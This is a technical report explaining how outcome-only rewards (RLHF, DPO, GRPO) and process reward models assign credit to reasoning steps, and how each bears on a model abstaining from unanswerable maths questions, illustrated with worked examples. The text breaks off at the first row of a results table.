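# Outcome-Only Training and Process Reward Models: What Each Teaches a Reasoning Model, and What Each Teaches About When to Abstain

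## What do outcome-only and step-by-step training each grade?

Many current large language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers improve that reasoning by scoring samples of it and then adjusting the model so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. An outcome-only signal gives one score to the whole response, based for example on whether a person preferred it to another response or whether its final answer matched an answer key. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning separately.

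Most comparisons of outcome-only and step-by-step training measure how often a model gets the right answer. The choice between them may also affect whether a model learns to decline questions it has no good basis for answering, but researchers have studied this much less.

### The model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, a policy is a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) applies the term to a language model that takes in a problem and the steps written so far and produces the next step. Each token can also be treated as an action. Either way, the policy is the language model, and training changes the probabilities it assigns to possible next steps or tokens.

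A trajectory, or trace, is the full sequence of reasoning steps and final response that the policy produces for one question. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, write it as τ = (τ₁, …, τₙ), where each τᵢ is a step, and extract the final answer from it. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their model to put each step on its own line so that a grader could find it. Other researchers insert a special marker between steps, or merge neighbouring lines into one.

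### Where the scores come from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's comparisons of a model's responses. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to build OpenAI's InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They had about 40 contractors rank the model's responses to each prompt, and trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which response the contractors would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly.

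Direct preference optimization (DPO) also trains on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt, with one marked as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to train without a separate reward model. Their method adjusts the policy directly to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores a model's responses without human graders. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training a language model after its initial training on raw text, introduced the name. For maths problems, its verifier is a short program that extracts the final number from a response and compares it with the known answer. A match earns 10 points and anything else earns 0.

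An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict one score for a complete response. For maths, developers usually train it on solutions that a program has marked right or wrong by their final answers, and it can then score new solutions to problems that have no answer key. InstructGPT's reward model is also an ORM in this broad sense, but it learns from human preferences instead of correctness. An ORM takes the whole response as input, although in maths the label it learns from depends only on the final answer. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes ORMs more loosely as judging only final answers.

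A process reward model (PRM) learns to score each step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark the steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels across 75,000 solutions. Other systems label a step by its chance of leading to a right answer, or by whether the confidence it expresses is warranted, rather than by its correctness.

Lightman and colleagues had a model write many solutions to each problem and used their PRM to pick the best. They never trained the solution-writing model on the PRM's scores. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), describes the method as rewarding each correct step, which is a fair account of the idea but misleading about the experiment. A reward model can provide reward during training or filter finished responses, and a result about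 one use does not automatically apply to the other.

"Outcome-only" describes the information in the feedback, which can be much less than the grader looked at. A contractor comparing two responses may read every line of both and choose based on a single bad step, but the training data record only which response they chose.

### Two reasons to decline

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of abstention, defines it as a response that refrains from directly answering the question. This includes "I don't know" as well as longer replies that point out which part of the question has no answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) also includes refusals based on human values, such as declining to help with something dangerous. This report doesn't count those refusals as abstention because they have little to do with uncertainty, which leaves two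 reasons to decline.

One is that the question is unanswerable, meaning that its text does not determine an answer. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, an owner asks how much of a drug to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but does not state the dog's weight. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) lists several kinds of unanswerable question: a maths problem that lacks a quantity, a question about a passage that does not contain the answer, and a question to which no one knows the answer. More detail would make the question about the dog's dose answerable but would not help with a question that nobody can answer, so AbstentionBench puts these cases in separate categories.

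The other reason is that the model does not know the answer. The birthplace of a minor nineteenth-century official may be recorded in a parish register, so the question has a definite answer, but a given model may not have learned it. Wen and colleagues reflect this difference in their notation, writing answerability as a(x), a function of the query x alone, and confidence as c(x, y), which also depends on the model's output y.

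Someone labeling training data can mark a question as unanswerable once, and the label holds for every model. Marking a question as one the model doesn't know the answer to requires testing that particular model, and the label can go out of date as training proceeds. Benchmarks do not always separate these two kinds of question. AbstentionBench includes questions with missing context, but also questions about events after a model's training data ends, which have answers that the model lacks. A single abstention score across such a benchmark therefore mixes the ability to recognize unanswerable questions with the ability to recognize gaps in the model's own knowledge.

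Declining also has its own failure, over-abstention: turning away a question that the model could have answered correctly.

### One question, six traces

The word problem "Three notebooks and a pen cost 11 euros; the pen costs 2. What does a notebook cost?" has the answer 3 euros. Deleting the pen's price leaves a question that reads almost the same but no longer has a determinate answer.

Researchers build real test sets this way. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of school maths problems in which each unanswerable question is an ordinary one with a single value removed, paired with the intact original. A model that always answers or always declines therefore cannot do well on both halves.

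Three traces respond to the answerable version:

- **A** subtracts 2 from 11, divides the remaining 9 by 3, and answers 3.
- **B** adds 2 to 11 to get 13, subtracts 4 for no reason to get 9, divides by 3, and answers 3.
- **C** declines, although nothing is missing.

And three respond to the version without the pen's price:

- **D** divides 11 by 3 and answers 11/3, without ever registering that the pen's price is missing.
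- **E** remarks that the pen's price is missing, assumes that it is 2, and answers 3.
- **F** remarks that the pen's price is missing and declines to name a figure.

All of these are plausible. Lightman and colleagues warn that automatic checks misgrade solutions like B, which reach the correct answer by incorrect reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence for D and F. It tested five open reasoning models on maths problems with defects such as deleted information, with instructions to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem could not be solved. Even so, the weakest model abstained on about 17% of the unanswerable problems in the main dataset and the strongest on about 54%. In one failure, the model used a $9.99 shipping charge that was not in the question.

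Trace E is unusual because the model answers after writing down the fact that should have stopped it. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that reasoning models gave definite final answers even when their reasoning expressed uncertainty. When Liu and colleagues interrupted failed traces partway and asked for an immediate answer, the model correctly abstained in a notable share of cases. They also describe a failure not shown in the six traces, in which the model keeps returning to the gap until it runs out of tokens without reaching a conclusion.

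*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes a model that answers without enough information as answering a different question from the one the user asked. D and E both fit this description. D answers "Three notebooks cost 11 euros; what does one cost?", and E answers the original problem with the price still in it. Both answer those questions correctly, so a grader would find no arithmetic error in either trace.

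### Which traces each grader can tell apart

The table compares three graders: a program that checks the final answer, a person who picks the better of two whole responses, and a person or PRM that marks every step.

| Traces | Final-answer check | Human preference | Step-by-step grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | No: both answer 3 | Only if the rater reads the working | Yes, at B's first step |
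| B and C | Yes, in B's favour | Yes, but the rater's standards decide which wins | Yes: B has bad steps, C an unjustified refusal |
| D and E | Not if the key says "cannot be determined" | Yes, if the rater notices that E flags the gap | Yes, if the labels cover the reading of the question as well as the arithmetic |
| E and F | Only if the key has an entry for unanswerable questions | Yes, but the rater's standards decide which wins | Yes, at E's assumed price, if an unsupported assumption counts as a fault |

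On the answerable question, the final-answer check gives A and B the same reward and gives C zero, as it would any wrong number. On the unanswerable question, the grades depend on the answer key. A verifier like Tulu 3's needs a known answer to compare with, so a question without one can't be used in training until someone decides what to put in the key. If they write "cannot be determined", F passes and D and E fail. But if a clerical error removed the pen's price from the text and the key is still 3, the check rewards E for its guess and gives F nothing.

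Human raters can respond to anything in a response, which makes preference the most flexible of the three and the hardest to predict. The raters who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A preference for A over B also doesn't show where B went wrong.

The step-by-step grader locates a fault only if its instructions define it as one. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that makes the correct solution unreachable unless the model undoes it. B fails this test as soon as it adds the 2. D is harder to grade because, with the price gone, there is no correct solution to become unreachable. The annotator has to decide whether "each notebook costs 11/3" is an incorrect statement or just correct arithmetic. An annotator who checks only the division will pass every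 step of D.

### Placing the reward and valuing abstention

That table involves two design choices that discussions of process supervision often conflate. The first is placement, or whether the reward attaches to the whole response or to each step. The second is whether the reward gives any credit for a justified "I can't tell". *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, lists outcome versus process as a matter of granularity, separate from the reward's source and format. What the reward gives credit for is another separate choice, and a developer can decide whether to credit justified abstention under either placement.

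*Tulu 3* scores the whole response and gives no reward for abstaining. Ouyang and colleagues also scored whole responses, but they told their labelers to reward "epistemic humility", and they suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked about a cannonball hitting a pumpkin at high speed, for example, it listed the factors involved and several possible outcomes, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. Scoring whole responses can therefore push a model to express doubt, even more than is useful.

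Among step-level systems, Lightman and colleagues labelled solutions to competition-style problems that all had checkable answers, so their labelers never saw an unanswerable question, where stopping would have been the right step. *HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) does include such cases, for models that answer questions about images. Each trace contains a description of the picture, followed by a judgment of whether it shows enough to support a conclusion. The label on that judgment penalizes unwarranted confidence even when the final verdict is right.

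Reddy and colleagues also isolated the effect of label placement by training an ORM on the same traces and from the same base model as their PRM, changing only where the labels went. Without such a control, a PRM-trained model might abstain more than an RLVR-trained one because of the step-level placement or simply because its training rewarded abstention. Step-level grading and rewarding abstention can occur separately in the notebook problem. A final-answer key that reads "cannot be determined" rewards F without grading any steps, while a PRM that checks only arithmetic gives D full marks on every line.

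## How does one verdict on a whole response change every step in it?

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The probability of a whole response is the product of these probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

Here x is the prompt, y is the response with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and π is the policy. Training can make y more likely only by changing the terms on the right, which cover the tokens of every step, good or bad.

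RLHF, DPO and RLVR all multiply each token's gradient by a number. The gradient is the direction in which to shift the model's parameters to make that token more likely, so a positive number raises the token's probability and a negative number lowers it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which writes several training methods in this form, calls the number a gradient coefficient. The methods differ in how they turn a single verdict into that number.

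### RLHF: turning choices into scores

Raters supply choices between responses, but reinforcement learning needs scores. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the two. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

p(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

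The logistic function σ converts any gap between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1, so equal scores give 50%. If three in four raters prefer trace A, which solves the notebook problem properly, to trace B, which reaches the same answer by bad arithmetic, then A's score is about 1.1 higher.

Developers fit a reward model to a set of such choices by minimizing the average of this loss, where y⁺ is the response the rater preferred and y⁻ the one the rater rejected:

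loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The loss is 0.69 when the model scores both responses equally, 0.13 when the preferred response is 2 points ahead, and 2.13 when it is 2 points behind. Rafailov and colleagues note that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A high score therefore means only that a response is better than other responses to the same prompt, all of which may be poor.

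The policy then trains on this objective:

maximize the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the copy's, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. Without this penalty, the policy could drift towards text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or settle on a single high-scoring answer.

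Developers have usually optimized this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm. Because the reward model's score arrives only at the last token, PPO trains another network, the value function, to predict the remaining reward from an unfinished response. It uses those predictions to compute a separate advantage for each token, so outcome-only feedback doesn't force a method to credit every token equally. But the value function has little to learn from except scores that arrive at the end, and *DeepSeekMath* points out that this can make it hard to train one that is accurate at every token.

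### DPO: the same objective without a reward model

DPO starts from the RLHF objective and removes the reward model by algebra. For any reward r, the policy that maximizes the objective has a known form:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

In words, the best policy takes the reference policy's probability for each response and scales it up or down according to the reward. Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would require a sum over every possible response, which is impractical, so the formula is of little direct use. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved it for the reward:

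r(x, y) = β log [ π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. The Z(x) term is the same in both scores, so it cancels. Substituting the remaining expression into the reward-model loss, with the policy in training in place of π_r, gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β log [ π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − β log [ π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ] )

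Each β log ratio acts as an implicit reward: it is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference policy. A step that reduces this loss moves the parameters in the direction

β · w · ( ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x) )

where the symbol ∇ stands for the gradient and the weight w is σ applied to the rejected response's implicit reward minus the preferred one's. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, both implicit rewards are 0, and w is 0.5. It approaches 1 for pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong and 0 for pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

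Because log π(y | x) is a sum over tokens, every token of the preferred response gets the coefficient +βw and every token of the rejected response gets −βw. If the two responses open with the same tokens, those terms cancel, so the shared opening contributes nothing to the update. A sound step that appears only in the rejected response has no matching term to cancel its own, so DPO makes it less likely.

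DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so training can also reduce it mostly by making the rejected response less likely. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) cites theoretical work that found DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of preferred ones.

### GRPO: one number per response

*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a common algorithm for RLVR, to avoid training a value function. The policy writes a group of responses to the same question, a verifier or reward model scores each one, and the algorithm computes each response's advantage from its reward rᵢ:

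Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy writes four responses to the notebook problem (three notebooks and a pen cost 11 euros, the pen costs 2) and only one gives the right answer, 3. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a population standard deviation of 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 for the right response and −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 for each of the others.

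| Trace | What it does | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Subtracts 2 from 11, divides 9 by 3, answers 3 | 1 | 1.73 |
| G | Subtracts 2 from 11, miscalculates 9 ÷ 3, answers 4 | 0 | −0.58 |
| H | Ignores the pen, answers 11/3 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | Declines to answer | 0 | −0.58 |

The calculation averages the squared distances by dividing their sum by the number of responses, as *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) does. Another common convention divides by one less than that number, which would give 1.5 and −0.5.

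The rarer outcome in a group gets the advantage of larger magnitude. If only one response in eight is right, it gets 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38, while a single wrong response among eight gets −2.65. When all the responses in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the question contributes nothing to the update. Trace C gets the same advantage as a wrong answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *TruthRL* that a group made up of only an abstention and a wrong answer with equal rewards would produce no preference between them.

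Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage when the only reward comes at the end. The reward still to come is then the same at every token, and GRPO subtracts the same group average from it each time.

Equal advantages don't produce equal changes in probability. A token to which the policy already gave a 99% probability can barely become more likely, while an unlikely token's probability can change much more. *DeepSeekMath*'s version also divides each response's total by its length, so a token in a long response counts for less than one in a short response. It limits how far a single update can change any token's probability and includes a KL penalty that varies from token to token. None of these adjustments depends on whether a step was correct.

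### Bad steps in right answers, good steps in wrong ones

If the policy had written trace B instead of trace A, the table's top row would be the same, and B's two faulty steps would each get 1.73. In a group with A, B and two wrong answers, A and B would each get exactly 1. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) points out more generally that every response the verifier accepts gets the same positive advantage. A type of solution that appears more often in the group therefore gets more total credit. If three responses used B's approach and one used A's, B's approach would get three times as much credit as A's.

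The same thing happens with calls to outside tools such as a code interpreter. *TACO* (2026) notes that GRPO reinforces a tool call whenever the trajectory ends in a correct answer, whether or not the call helped, and penalizes a correct call if a later one makes the answer wrong.

A learned reward model can separate A from B if the raters' choices did. *DeepSeekMath* ran GRPO with a reward model instead of an answer check. If such a model scores A above B and the group contains only those two, A gets +1 and B gets −1, whatever the size of the gap. This ranks the responses correctly, but every step in B gets −1, including the final division of 9 by 3, which was correct arithmetic.

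Trace G has the opposite problem, because its correct first step, 11 − 2 = 9, gets the same −0.58 as the wrong division that follows. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled 3,000 wrong responses during training and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. The steps before the first error made up 34% of the response on average.

They also tested whether those openings were worth keeping. A model attempted each of the 30 competition problems in AIME 2025 32 times. They cut each wrong attempt off just before its first error and sampled 32 continuations from that point. For 8 problems that the model had failed on all 32 attempts, at least one of these openings led to a right answer. This shows that outcome-only training penalizes some openings from which the model can succeed. It doesn't show how much the openings helped, because a problem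 with 32 failed attempts could get up to 1,024 continuations, and some of the successes might have come from the extra tries alone.

In GRPO, the penalty on a good step in one response can offset credit for the same step in another. Responses A and G both open with 11 − 2 = 9. If they word it identically and are equally long, the step gets 1.73 from A and −0.58 from G, for a net push of 1.15 in its favour. Liu and colleagues describe this as a conflict between gradients, since part of the credit from the right response only offsets the penalty from the wrong one. If all four responses had opened with that step, its net push would have been 0, which is reasonable because a step that all four share can't explain why only one succeeded.

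### What many verdicts can add up to

Researchers often say that outcome-only feedback gives no information about individual steps, which is true of each verdict taken alone. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines the outcome reward as 0 at every token except the last. This reward doesn't show where an error lies. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that outcome-only GRPO therefore gives each response in a batch a single weight, so it can't credit one step of a response while penalizing the next.

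Over many responses, though, training on these verdicts can still reinforce good steps more than bad ones. Mishra and colleagues explain that the final reward is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of how good a choice each token was at that point. Single estimates are often wrong, as they are for B's and G's first steps, but they are right on average.

Suppose the policy opens with 11 − 2 = 9 half the time and then reaches the right answer in 90% of cases. Otherwise it opens with 11 + 2 = 13 and reaches the right answer by luck in 10% of cases. Half of the responses are right, so the rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Over large groups, responses that open with the subtraction get an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8, and those that open with the addition get −0.8. About one in ten of the responses that open with the addition is right and reinforces that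 step, but the nine wrong ones outweigh it.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) gives a general version of this calculation for whole chains of reasoning. As groups grow large, the expected advantage of a response with correct reasoning approaches

(1 − p)(α − β) / σ

where p is the share of responses with correct reasoning, α is the chance that correct reasoning produces a right answer, β is the same chance for incorrect reasoning, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. (Here β and σ have nothing to do with the KL penalty or the logistic function.) Putting in 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 gives 0.8 again.

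The result assumes that α is larger than β, meaning that sound reasoning reaches right answers more often than unsound reasoning. That is plausible for most maths problems, but it isn't guaranteed for every bad habit. If a policy's pointless detours always cancelled out, as B's does, α and β would be equal and training would not discourage the detour, however many samples it used. Averaging over outcomes favours steps that lead to right answers, whether or not those steps are correct.

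Human comparisons can provide more information than final-answer checks. If raters keep rejecting responses with working like B's, a reward model that scores the whole response can learn to give such working lower scores, even though no single pair records the reason. DPO can learn from the same pairs directly. When developers instead build preference pairs by checking final answers, A and B both count as right, so they can't be paired with each other.

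### Step-DPO: preferences about single steps

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, argued that DPO helps little with long mathematical solutions because the first error often comes midway, and rejecting the entire solution also discards the correct steps before it. They kept DPO's loss but changed what it compares. Each training example contains a problem, a run of correct opening steps s₁ to sₖ₋₁, and two candidates for the next step, one correct (s⁺) and one incorrect (s⁻):

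loss = −log σ( β log [ π(s⁺ | x, s₁ … sₖ₋₁) / π_ref(s⁺ | x, s₁ … sₖ₋₁) ] − β log [ π(s⁻ | x, s₁ … sₖ₋₁) / π_ref(s⁻ | x, s₁ … sₖ₋₁) ] )

The opening steps appear only as context, so the loss does not raise or lower their probability. For trace G, the context would be 11 − 2 = 9, the correct next step would be 9 ÷ 3 = 3, and the incorrect one would be 9 ÷ 3 = 4. The tokens within a step still share one coefficient, but the training data now identify the faulty step. Step-DPO is therefore a form of process supervision, although it needs no process reward model and uses almost the same mathematics as DPO.

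Lai and colleagues built about 10,000 such examples in three stages:

1. They had the model solve problems with known answers and kept the solutions whose final answers were wrong.
2. People or GPT-4 read each of these solutions up to its first error.
3. The model continued from just before the error several times. From a continuation that reached the right answer, they took the first step as the correct candidate.

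In one of their examples, the model needs the remainder when −2505 is divided by 12. The rejected step adds 12 × 210 and gets 30, but the sum is 15. The chosen step divides instead and correctly gets 3.

A continuation can reach the right answer even if the step taken from it is unsound, so Lai and colleagues also describe having people or GPT-4 filter out faulty ones. They have no such check when they collect errors. A solution like trace B ends in a right answer, so it never enters the pool, and nobody marks its first step as wrong.

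Step-DPO's measured advantage over ordinary DPO was modest. With 5,000 training examples, a 7-billion-parameter model went from 54.8% on the MATH benchmark to 55.0% with DPO and 55.8% with Step-DPO. A 72-billion-parameter model went from 61.7% to 62.5% with DPO and 64.1% with Step-DPO. The test set has 5,000 problems, so Step-DPO solved about 40 more than DPO with the smaller model and 80 more with the larger. The smaller model did slightly better when the correct steps came from the model itself (55.8%) than when GPT-4 wrote the corrections (55.1%). Lai and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's wording, which the model was unlikely to have produced on its own.

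Later methods differ in which steps they compare and how they judge them. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) trains on all the steps in a solution instead of only the first wrong one, weighting them with scores from a process reward model. The survey of reward models by Liu and colleagues describes two other methods. MCTS-DPO explores many possible continuations as a tree and pairs high-scoring steps with low-scoring ones. Step-KTO combines feedback on steps with feedback on the final answer.

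A step's advantage is how much it improves the expected result. *GPO* (2025) shows that if the preferred step in each pair has the higher advantage, training on the pairs has the same optimum as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by the exponential of its advantage. Step preferences can therefore supply the separate number for each step that GRPO lacks, as long as they track how much each step helps.

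That condition depends on the labels, which differ between versions of Step-DPO. Lai and colleagues had people or GPT-4 look for the first mistake. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which uses Step-DPO for comparison, took its labels from a process reward model instead. In that system, a step counts as correct if completions sampled from that point, at least eight per step, are consistent with a correct final answer.

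## How is a process reward model trained, and what does a step label mean?

A process reward model learns from solutions split into steps, with a label on each step. It predicts labels for new steps, and developers combine those predictions when they need a single score for a whole solution. Most of the difficulty lies in the labels, because hiring people to label steps is expensive and the cheaper substitutes don't measure quite the same thing.

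### Cutting a solution into steps

The simplest way to divide a solution into steps is to split it at line breaks, but models use line breaks inconsistently. When building *ProcessBench*, a test of how well models find errors, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found some solutions chopped into short fragments and others written in long paragraphs that combined several pieces of reasoning. They removed all the line breaks and had a language model insert new ones at more regular points. The size of a step matters because one label has to cover everything in it. If a step contains a correct subtraction and a wrong division, a negative label counts against both.

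When a PRM supplies rewards during training, the policy also has to write responses that can be split into steps. Reddy and colleagues first trained their policy on 1,000 examples of HumblePRM's input format. During reinforcement learning, they gave a reward of 0 to any response that their program couldn't split into steps.

### PRM800K: labels from people

Lightman and colleagues released their 800,000 step labels as a dataset called PRM800K, which covers 12,000 competition-style maths problems. The labelers saw each problem's correct final answer but no worked solution, and they marked every step according to these rules:

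- **Neutral:** the step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify.
- **Positive:** the step meets the neutral standard and also makes progress towards the solution.
- **Negative:** anything else.

A negative mark doesn't always indicate a mistake, since a step can be unreasonable without stating anything false. To qualify, labelers had to match the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

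For about 95% of the dataset, labelers stopped at the first negative step. Later steps are hard to judge because they may be valid reasoning from a wrong result. For example, a solution might miscalculate the price of a notebook as 4 euros and then correctly double it to get 8 for two notebooks. Stopping early also kept the comparison with outcome supervision simple. For a correct solution, step labels carry the same information as a single verdict, and for an incorrect one they add only the location of the first error.

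A PRM learns little from labels on obviously bad solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore scored many solutions with their latest PRM and sent labelers the ones that scored highest despite a wrong final answer. Each of these contained at least one error that the PRM had missed. They repeated this for ten rounds, retraining the PRM between rounds.

They estimated that selecting solutions this way is about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions at random. The estimate comes from a simulation in which their large PRM replaced the human labelers, because human labels would have cost too much. The simulation used one fixed model to select the solutions. When they retrained that model between rounds, as they had in the real data collection, the process became unstable and the results were no better.

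Partly because of this selection, only 14% of the solutions in PRM800K end in a right answer, although 73% of the individual steps are correct. So the labelers probably saw few solutions like trace B, which reaches the right answer to the notebook problem by bad arithmetic.

### Training the model to predict the labels

A PRM is usually a language model with a changed output. It reads the problem and the solution, and at the last token of step i it gives a probability rᵢ that the step deserves a positive label. Language models of this kind read from left to right, so the prediction depends only on the problem and the steps up to that point. Training minimizes this loss:

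loss = −Σᵢ [ yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ) ]

Here yᵢ is 1 if the step's label is positive and 0 if it is negative. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 on a positive step and 2.30 on a negative one. Tokens in the middle of a step add nothing to the loss. One pass over a finished solution scores all its steps. Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM to predict three labels instead of two, but *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) found little difference between the two approaches.

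Some newer verifiers write out their reasoning before they label anything. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) trains a verifier that reads a whole mathematical proof, discusses it, and then marks each step as correct or incorrect. Although the verifier grades individual steps, it learns through GRPO from a single score per response. For a proof that contains an error, most of that score is the share of correct steps the verifier recognizes multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it recognizes, so a verifier that calls every step correct gets zero for this part.

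### Monte Carlo labels

Math-Shepherd replaced human labelers with an automatic procedure. Wang and colleagues defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To estimate it, they had a second model, the completer, continue the solution from that step N times, and counted the number of continuations c that reached the known answer. The count gives two possible labels:

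soft label = c / N

hard label = 1 if c is at least 1, otherwise 0

With eight continuations per step, the notebook problem (three notebooks and a pen cost 11 euros, the pen costs 2) might give these results:

| Solution so far | Right answers out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 − 2 = 9 | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 11 + 2 = 13 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 11 − 2 = 9, 9 ÷ 3 = 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

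In the second row, one continuation happened to recover from the mistake, so the hard label marks a wrong step as correct. If each continuation from 13 has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer, the chance that at least one of eight does so is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. With four continuations it is 34%, so taking more samples makes this mislabeling more common.

Wang and colleagues compared hard and soft labels with their own marks on 160 steps from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. With their largest completer, hard labels reached 86% agreement at four continuations. As they added more continuations, that agreement fell, while soft labels kept getting closer to the human marks.

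The opposite error is likely on hard problems, because a Monte Carlo label depends on the completer's ability as well as on whether the step is sound. If the completer succeeds only 10% of the time even after a sound step, there is a 43% chance that all eight continuations fail and the step gets a label of 0.

The procedure also needs a lot of computation. Sampling eight continuations at each step of a 16-step solution takes 128 continuations. OmegaPRM, introduced in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), reduces this with a search for the first error, which *MM-PRM* (2025) describes as divide-and-conquer. The search tests a step near the middle of a wrong solution. If any continuation from there succeeds, it looks for the error in the second half, and otherwise in the first. Four such tests can find the first error among 16 steps, using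 32 continuations. The search treats any successful continuation as a sign that no error has happened yet, so a continuation that recovers from an earlier error can send it to the wrong half.

### Labels from judges and proof checkers

A developer can also ask another language model to check each step of a solution. This avoids the problem of lucky continuations, but the accuracy of the labels depends on how well that model does mathematics. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team tested this approach in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge.

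Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues took labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. They had a model write proofs in which every English sentence came with a matching line of Lean code. Lean checked the code, and the researchers labelled the first failing step and every later step as incorrect. A second model tried to filter out cases where only the code was at fault. This produced 152,000 step labels for 10,634 proofs without human annotation.

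Lean checks the code exactly, but the label applies to the English sentence. Another model reviewed 30 steps labelled as unjustified assumptions, the most common type of error, and classified 13 as sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to correct steps whose Lean code failed and that the filter missed.

### Comparing the labels on ProcessBench

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to maths problems, from grade-school to Olympiad level. For each one, a model has to name the first step that contains an error or report that there is none. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training and kept a solution only if three of them, out of at most five, gave the same answer. They discarded about 30% for lack of agreement.

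The F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one. A model that approves every solution scores 0 because it finds no errors. A model that finds 35.2% of the errors and accepts 71.9% of the correct solutions scores 47.3, which is below the ordinary average of 53.6.

The annotations also show how common traces like B are. Among solutions with right final answers, 3.5% contained a faulty step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The last two benchmarks consist mostly of Olympiad-level problems. These errors undermine Monte Carlo labels most on hard problems, where a right answer is the weakest evidence that the steps leading to it were correct.

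Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on labels from different sources and tested them in two ways. In the best-of-8 test, the PRM chose one of eight solutions to each problem and was scored only on whether that solution's final answer was correct.

| Source of labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
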